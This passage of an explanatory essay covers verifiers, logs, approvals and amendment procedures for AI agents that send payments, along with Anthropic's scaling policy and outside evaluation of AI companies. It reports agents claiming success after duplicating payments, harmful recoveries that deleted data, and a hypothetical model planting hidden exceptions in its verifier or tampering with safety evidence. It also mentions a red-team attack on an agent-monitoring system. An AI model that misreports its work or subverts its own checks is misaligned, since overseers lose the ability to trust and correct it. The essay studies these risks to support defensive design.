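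Recording a payment before sending it also protects the payment limit. Suppose the executor sent $6,000 to a new account and crashed before recording it. If the verifier rebuilt its totals from the log after a restart, it would find nothing for that account and allow another $6,000. When the record comes first, a crash can leave the total too high but never too low, so the worst result is an unnecessary request for a signature.

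If the company skipped the decision, it would make forbidden payments and log them accurately. It also needs the nightly comparison to detect any payment that bypassed the executor.

### A crash between two steps

| When the crash happens | What the log contains | What the bank has done |
|---|---|---|
| After the decision, before the record | No order | Nothing |
| After the record, before sending | An order with no result | Nothing |
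| After sending, before recording the reply | An order with no result | Perhaps paid |

If the log has no order, the agent can safely propose the payment again. An order with no result is harder to handle, because the log can't show whether the bank received it. If the executor resends the order and the bank had already paid, $24,000 will be paid out on a single signature. If the executor doesn't resend it, the supplier may never get paid.

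*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how nine language models handle this uncertainty in six simulated services. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six most capable models almost always checked before retrying, and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate on these delayed requests, at 25%. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, a good reason to trust the bank statement over the agent's report.

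Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. An order can time out because it never reached the bank, or because it is stuck and will arrive in, say, three hours. Until the delayed order arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. A program that resends a lost order within an hour will therefore also resend the delayed one, and the bank will pay twice. Waiting works only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. With simulated delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still led to duplicates in 16% of episodes.

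The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that lets the receiver recognize copies of a request and act on only one. When every service accepted such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents resent 432 delayed requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

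In the payment example, the approval number can serve as the key if the bank accepts one. The executor stores the number in the log before its first attempt, so after a crash it can read the unfinished order and resend it with the same number. Romanchuk and Bondar also require the decision, the record and the effect to happen as one indivisible step. A company can't do this when the effect happens on a bank's computer, but a stored key still achieves the important result of one payment for each recorded order. Without a key, somebody should ask the bank whether the payment went through before the executor resends the order.

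The agent should not control the recovery. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of these failures led to a harmful recovery (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The others deleted a user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. A program that checked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm. Nearly all the confirmed failures came from a simulated shopping service, and many involved older models, so the rate for payments could be quite different.

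In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov also let one model supply its own identifiers. This did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier each time it rewrote its code. An executor that instead identified operations by their contents would treat two genuine $3,000 invoices from one supplier as duplicates. The executor should therefore take the identifier from the approval, and any new order the agent proposes after a crash should go back to the verifier.

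### How the checks are arranged

Suppose the verifier misses one bad payment in 100 and the employee misses one in five. The share of bad payments that gets through depends on how the company combines the two checks.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Bad payments that pass |
|---|---|---:|
| Verifier alone | 0.01 | 1% |
| Both must approve every payment, and their errors are independent | 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.2% |
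| Both must approve, but the employee trusts the verifier and misses four in five of the bad payments it passed | 0.01 × 0.8 | 0.8% |
| The employee sees only the payments that the verifier flags, and can release them | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 | 20.8% |

If an employee can release flagged payments, about 20 times as many bad payments go through as with the verifier alone. The employee never sees the bad payments that the verifier misses, and releases a fifth of those that the verifier catches. If the employee had the same 86.4% miss rate as the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study, 86.5% of all bad payments would go through.

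When both must approve, the employee can't make the result worse than the verifier's own 1%. But any improvement depends on how often the employee catches the payments the verifier missed, and trust in the verifier can remove most of that improvement. Two models that share errors cause the same problem. The calculation also assumes that the verifier doesn't get worse, but its engineers may take less care because a person checks everything afterwards.

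Companies still have a reason to let people release flagged payments. Suppose 10 payments in 10,000 are bad and the verifier flags 5% of the honest ones. The employee would then receive about 10 bad payments and 500 honest ones. Releasing two of the bad ones is a loss, but refusing all 510 would leave 500 honest payments unpaid. Sending all 10,000 to the employee would cause approval fatigue, and the employee would probably miss well over one in five of the bad payments.

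A better arrangement has the verifier refuse some payments outright and escalate others to the employee. Suppose that out of 1,000 bad payments the verifier refuses 900, escalates 90 and misses 10. If the employee releases 18 of the 90, 28 bad payments (2.8%) get through. The company could have the verifier refuse any payment whose account differs from the one on the purchase order, and give the employee no way to release it. A payment above the limit would have to pass the verifier's other tests and have a signature. The verifier would handle smaller payments alone.

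### Separation of privilege and of duty

Requiring two approvals applies separation of privilege, the principle that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle is relevant to computers. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command. The protection disappears if one person can use both keys. For example, an administrator who runs the verifier and can also register new signing devices could approve a payment alone.

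Separation of duty, a principle from business practice, gives different parts of a transaction to different people, so that a dishonest person needs an accomplice. For example, a clerk may prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but must not issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared themselves. David Clark and David Wilson formalised the principle for computer systems in 1987, when they compared commercial security policies, which aimed to keep records correct despite fraud and error, with military ones, which aimed mainly to protect secrets.

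In the payment example, the agent prepares the payment and the employee approves it. The employee should not also be able to create purchase orders, because they could then invent a purchase and approve the payment for it. Two signatures on the payment order would not fix this if both people relied on the same false purchase order.

### Evidence at the point of action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) extends separation of duty to the facts behind a decision. Salfeld-Nebgen starts by observing that institutions govern doctors, judges and financial officers by requiring evidence when they act, without monitoring how they think. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a check for dangerous interactions, and a different body vouches for each.

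Under this proposal, an agent plans freely but can't carry out designated high-risk actions by itself. It declares what it intends to do, and a central program called the hub issues a random identifier and a list of the evidence required. The agent collects a signed statement, or attestation, from an independent source for each item on the list. Every attestation includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't use it for another action or after it expires. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed policy, refusing by default. If the policy allows the action, the hub carries it out or issues a narrow permission for it, and logs the decision with its evidence.

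For the $12,000 payment, the supplier's bank could attest to the account holder's name, the warehouse to the delivery and the employee to the approval. A fraudster who controlled the warehouse's computer could fake its attestation but would still need the other two.

However, three attestations of three different facts check each fact only once. If each source wrongly confirms a false fact 1% of the time, a payment whose only fault is a false account name passes 1% of the time, because only the supplier's bank checks the name. The rate would fall to one in a million only if all three facts were false and the errors were independent.

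Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that a fact can change between the attestation and the action, that a source can be wrong or compromised, and that an agent can split a harmful goal into steps that each have proper evidence. A short expiry reduces the time gap but doesn't eliminate it. The paper describes a proof of concept and reports no tests of how well it stops bad actions. The design's main advantage over an ordinary verifier is that an auditor can check each fact's signature instead of relying on the operator's account of what the verifier knew.

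Romanchuk and Bondar's conditions, published in March 2026, concern how a system reaches an action more than the evidence for it. They require that the system decide, record and act in that order, and that nothing can take effect without going through the check. An auditor must also be able to apply the recorded version of the rule to the recorded context and reach the same decision, which is why the log stores the rule's version and the verifier's facts for the payment. The auditor can't repeat the employee's judgement this way and can only confirm that the signature was valid.

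They also apply these conditions to changes that let a system do more later. In their example, a system installs a payment tool and receives a new credential but makes no payment, so a verifier that checks only payments would have nothing to check. The company should therefore decide on and record a change such as giving its agent a second bank login before the change takes effect. These conditions are definitions, not findings about real systems, and Romanchuk and Bondar say that meeting them does not imply safety. A company could meet them all and still be enforcing a badly chosen limit.

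### The cost of failing closed

A system fails closed if it refuses actions when a check isn't working, and fails open if it lets them through. The payment system has to fail closed to keep its guarantee. Otherwise, a fraudster who got the agent to crash the verifier by flooding it with proposals could then send any amount.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusing access unless it has been permitted. They point out that a mistake under this rule tends to block legitimate use, which people quickly notice, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through and may go unnoticed. The same difference makes failing closed unpopular, because people see the payments it delays but not the frauds it prevents.

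A broken check can also stop far more than one company's payments. On 12 June 2025, Google's cloud services had an outage after a crash in Service Control, a program that checks quotas and policies. According to Google's report, as quoted by Willison (2025), a policy change containing blank fields spread worldwide within seconds. New code in Service Control could not handle the blanks, so the program kept crashing. Google had released this code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a policy change of this kind, so the gradual release never tested it.

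According to a copy of the report published by Ventrata, a Google customer, the code had a "red-button" for turning off the new check. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's statement in the report that enabling the feature gradually, project by project, would have caught the fault in staging, before it reached customers. The payment company should likewise test each new version of its rule and account list, including versions with missing fields, on a copy of the verifier.

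Every extra component that must work adds some downtime. If the verifier, the log and the executor each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three work together about 99.7% of the time. Payments would then stop for about 26 hours a year, compared with nine hours for a single component. A missing approval or log entry should still block a payment, but the company can avoid some downtime by letting payments continue when a witness is missing, which only lengthens the period in which somebody could rewrite the log undetected.

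People cause longer delays than programs do. Romanchuk and Bondar model the number of items waiting for review as

Bₜ₊₁ = max(0, Bₜ + Aₜ − R)

where Bₜ is the backlog at the start of day *t*, Aₜ is the number of new requests that day and R is the number that reviewers can handle in a day. If 60 payments a day need a signature and the employee can review 50, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days, 200 payments are waiting and a new request takes four days to reach the front. The company has to send fewer payments for review or add reviewers, since working through the same queue more quickly would mean approving without looking.

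Delays like this can lead people to ask for exceptions. A manager may want to pay an important supplier without waiting, and engineers may want a switch that turns the verifier off during an outage. Each exception is another way to send a payment to the bank, and a fraudster can ask for it by claiming that an invoice is urgent. A safer exception replaces only the part that has failed. If the verifier is down, two employees could sign one payment up to a fixed amount. Their approval would expire within an hour, and the executor would still record the order before sending it.

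## Who can change the rule and its enforcers

Suppose a manager asks an engineer to raise the company's payment limit from $10,000 to $100,000 for one afternoon. The agent proposes sending $80,000 to a new account, the verifier compares the amount with the current limit and allows it, and the executor sends the money. The engineer then restores the old limit. Every component worked correctly, but the payment went through because the operator could override a rule that the agent could not.

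Operators need some power to change the rule and its enforcers so that they can correct a badly written rule, comply with a new law or replace a verifier that keeps crashing. How much this power weakens the guarantee depends on who is relying on the guarantee.

### Three audiences for a guarantee

A company can protect itself from its own agent by running the verifier and the log on machines that the agent can't reach, even if the company's administrators can change both. An employee could still misuse an administrator's account, so the company might require two administrators for every change.

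Clients need more than this. Suppose the company starts paying invoices for 50 client firms with the clients' money. The company might raise the payment limit to clear a backlog, or edit the log to hide an expensive mistake. If it can reconfigure the verifier without anyone else's approval, a client can do little more than trust it. The client needs a limit that the bank enforces and won't raise without the client's consent, and a witness for the log that the company doesn't control.

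If fraudsters use the service to move stolen money, the victims may be members of the public who have no contract with the company, its clients or the bank, all of which might save money by loosening the checks. Protecting the victims requires an enforcer with no stake in the payments, such as a regulator that can inspect the system and stop it, and evidence that outsiders can examine.

Each wider audience needs more separate enforcers, which usually know less and act more slowly. The company's verifier can compare an invoice with a purchase order in milliseconds. The bank normally receives only the payment order, and a regulator may learn nothing until an annual report. A company that serves all three audiences should therefore keep its own checks and add the outside ones.

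### The choice of rules and choices within rules

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock distinguished choosing rules from making decisions under them. People who would disagree about a decision may still agree on a rule in advance, because they don't yet know which side they will be on. For example, a sales manager and a finance director who disagree today about rushing a $12,000 payment could probably have agreed on a limit in January, when neither knew whose supplier would want quick payment.

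*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, July 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents that run buildings. It proposes ordinary rules, which the parties can change easily, and entrenched rules, which take a more demanding procedure to change. A verifier separate from the agents enforces both.

The paper's worked example is an office building on a summer afternoon. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26°C, and the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for payment if it logs the change. An entrenched rule sets an absolute maximum of 28°C to protect occupants who have no part in the negotiation. Changing that maximum requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature.

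The electricity grid's agent asks the building to use 120 kW less for two hours. The building operator's agent proposes to let the rooms warm up. The verifier predicts a peak of 27.5°C, give or take one degree, and rejects the proposal because the worst case, 28.5°C, is above the ceiling. The operator's agent then proposes a smaller change, with extra cooling beforehand. This lowers the worst case to 27.9°C, and the verifier accepts 47 seconds after the grid's request. Meanwhile, the agents relax the ordinary limit to 27°C, but none of them can change the ceiling. Ghoroghi has not tested the design on a building, and chose the one-degree margin for illustration.

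The payment company could divide its rules in the same way. Adding a supplier to the list of known accounts is an ordinary change, which a finance employee can make after checking the supplier's details. The $10,000 limit, the definition of a new account, the list of people who may sign and the verifier's code belong in the entrenched group. Changes that tighten an entrenched rule could take effect at once, while those that loosen one could wait seven days. The delay gives other people time to object. It also prevents the manager in the opening example, who wanted a higher limit for one afternoon, from getting it in time.

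The company must also decide how many people have to agree. Buchanan and Tullock weigh two costs. As a rule requires more votes, the harm that a decision can impose on those who oppose it falls, but the cost of reaching agreement rises. If E(*k*) is the expected cost of harmful decisions when *k* people must agree, and D(*k*) is the cost of getting their agreement, the best *k* is the one that minimises

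E(*k*) + D(*k*)

Suppose five people vote independently on changes to the payment rule. Each has a 20% chance of supporting a harmful change and a 90% chance of supporting a useful one.

| Votes required | Harmful changes adopted | Useful changes adopted |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% |

Requiring four of the five votes looks sensible here, while requiring unanimity would block two in five useful changes. But if all five voters report to the manager who wants the change, their votes may be little more of a check than a single vote.

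The voting procedure needs the same protection as the limit. If three people could amend the procedure, they could lower the threshold to three and then raise the limit. Ghoroghi would also keep the rules and the enforcement code under version control, with a record of every amendment, because entrenching a rule is pointless if somebody can secretly change how it is enforced.

The governed agents should not vote on changes to the rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes an experiment in which they do. In each round, an agent may propose up to two amendments that add, modify or repeal a rule, and the agents then vote without debate. Any rule they adopt appears as text in their prompts. This process might produce useful conventions for cooperation, but it can't produce a binding rule, because the agents can repeal whatever obstructs them.

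### When the agent writes the verifier's code

Suppose the verifier resets its totals an hour late, and the company asks a coding agent to fix the fault. If that agent runs on the same model as the payment agent, or is the same agent with more tools, the governed system now controls part of its own enforcement. The verifier is then no longer independent of that system, even if it runs on a separate machine.

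An honest mistake in a rule could be hard to spot. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements from English into executable rules. Three translations ran and looked correct but contained the wrong rule. Two of these placed a duty on the wrong people, and in one of those two, GPT-4's comments stated the correct expectation. A reviewer who read the comments and checked that the code ran would have approved that translation.

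Four translations by an old model are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. But tests that only check that the code runs will miss these mistakes, whichever model wrote the code.

A model with contrary aims could deliberately make the verifier skip certain payments, such as those whose invoice numbers end in a particular sequence. It could also tamper with the evidence people use to judge it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists such tampering among the risks of relying heavily on AI inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. The company recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments.

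The payment company can still use AI-written code. The agent can propose a change, a person who knows the payment rule can write the tests, and two people can review the change before an administrator installs it. The agent should not have access to the credentials for any of these human steps. Because the verifier is so short, the company could also ask for a machine-checked proof that its code meets a formal statement of the rule. A person must still read that statement, because code proved to meet the wrong rule would repeat the errors that Wiles found.

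### Who checks the checker

The reviewers may be careless and the proof checker may contain a bug, so somebody has to check them as well. This chain of checks could go on forever, so designers try to end it where the remaining trust is easiest to justify.

Designers can make each checker smaller than the thing it checks, until the last one is small enough for several engineers to read independently. This helps them check the program's logic but not the facts it receives.

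Parties with opposing interests can also check each other. The company and the bank can each keep a total of the day's payments and compare the totals every night. The bank doesn't want to be blamed for the company's errors, and the company doesn't want to pay for the bank's, so both have a reason to check without a superior making them do it. This fails if both would gain from hiding the same error, or if they bought their software from the same supplier.

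Ghoroghi adds a right of appeal. A party that disputes a refusal can take it to an independent audit body run by people, and the parties can inspect a log of the verifier's prediction errors, version and calibration dates. Ghoroghi also warns that this openness may let agents exploit the verifier's margin of error.

People outside the arrangement can help scrutinize it when the evidence is public. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the wording of the questions. Anthropic's argument and METR's objections are both public, so readers don't have to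 take either on trust. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI can fix these vulnerabilities, but it isn't obliged to do so because they were made public.

The programmer Ken Thompson described the limit of these safeguards in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Anybody reading the compiler's source would notice the alteration, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source. Each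 new compiler built with the altered one would still add the password to the login program, although its own source code was clean.

In the payment example, engineers could read every line of source code for the verifier and its compiler, find nothing wrong, and still install a verifier with a hidden exception. Thompson concluded that you can't fully trust code you did not create entirely yourself. A coding agent with access to the company's build tools could, in principle, plant such a fault where nobody reviewing the verifier would look. The company should therefore build the verifier with tools that no agent can modify.

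David Wheeler later developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's clean source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is unaltered and always gives the same output for the same input, the final version will match it bit for bit. A hidden alteration would show up as a difference unless the second compiler contained a matching one. The engineer then has to trust only that the two compilers don't contain the same alteration, which is much easier to believe than that a particular one is unaltered. Some trust always remains, so a guarantee should state what it assumes without checking.

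### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies face the same problem when they make promises about their own models. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

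Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly on safety, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

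In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases, and Anthropic decides whether either applies. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

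The company also controls the amendments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company, but consultation does not give it a veto. There is no waiting period, so Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

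Some of those amendments strengthened outside checks. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve its choice of external reviewers. But a change from May 2025 shows the risk of easy amendment. That month, Anthropic first activated a stricter set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, and also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security standard had to stop. It said the threats in question didn't warrant protection against such insiders. That may be correct, but an outsider would find it more convincing if Anthropic had made the change long before the standard applied.

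The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The board could change the rule at any time, so those people were really relying on the board. Like the English Crown's promises to its lenders, the pledge was least secure when Anthropic had the most to lose by keeping it.

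### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The same report, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Both companies partly disputed this.

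Anthropic announced firmer terms ten days later. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

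An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

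OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge, because the projects are short, access is limited, and no project checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

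These evaluators can expose a problem but can't stop a model's release. The developer chooses them, gives them access and, in some cases, pays them. Having them is still much better than having no outside evaluation, especially where they can publicly challenge a redaction.

### The accord and the state laws

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledges are voluntary, and NPR took the accord as a sign that the government planned no regulation for now.

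States can impose duties that a company can't drop by changing its policy. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it as a transparency bill that Anthropic backed. Two California proposals from 2025 concern the auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also take reports of their misconduct.

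Public officials can also obtain commitments without a new law. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security.

| Arrangement | Who enforces it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic, with outside reviewers who can criticise but not block | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust |
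| Embedded evaluators | The companies, under pressure from what evaluators publish | Each company, in agreement with its evaluators |
| White House accord | The companies that signed it | The companies, since it is voluntary |
| OpenAI's concessions | The two attorneys general | OpenAI, but only with their agreement |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state | The legislature |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Certifiers that the attorney general designates | The legislature |
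| California AB 1405, as introduced | A state agency | The legislature |

The arrangements in the lower rows suit the public better because the company can't release itself from them. But an annual audit may find a breach many months after it happened, and a certifier that competes for developers' business may hesitate to refuse them certification. Legislatures also change their rules, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's logging and oversight duties, though they normally have to amend a law in public, which gives opponents a chance to respond.

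### Locking in mistakes

The main objection to entrenched rules is that some of them will be wrong. For example, Anthropic's early policy required a comprehensive assessment every three months, and the company found that this forced its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It also later judged that its threshold for autonomous capabilities was too low to justify the safeguards attached to it. If an outside body had needed a year to approve each correction, Anthropic might have spent that year following rules that made its safety work worse.

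The objection is strong against entrenching details but much weaker against entrenching a few limits and the procedure for changing them. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for revising the written principles that guide an AI model, warns that a constitution loses its function if it is too fluid, and asks which changes should need a higher threshold. The payment example suggests setting the threshold according to the harm a mistake could do. A limit that is too strict delays a supplier's payment by a few days, while wrongly removing the limit could lose the money permanently. It therefore makes sense to let one person tighten the rule but to require several people's approval and a delay to loosen it.

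This answer doesn't suit every system. If refusing an action can do serious harm, as when a verifier blocks cooling in an overheated building, the people affected need a fast appeal and compensation for wrongful refusals. Ghoroghi includes both. The company could also make entrenched rules expire after two years unless the voters renew them, although anyone who dislikes a rule would then have a reason to wait for it to expire.

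A better amendment procedure would not have saved Anthropic's pledge to pause. The company's main argument in February was that a developer who paused alone might let less careful ones set the pace, and a seven-day delay or a larger majority would not change that. The remedy would be a rule that also binds competitors. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.
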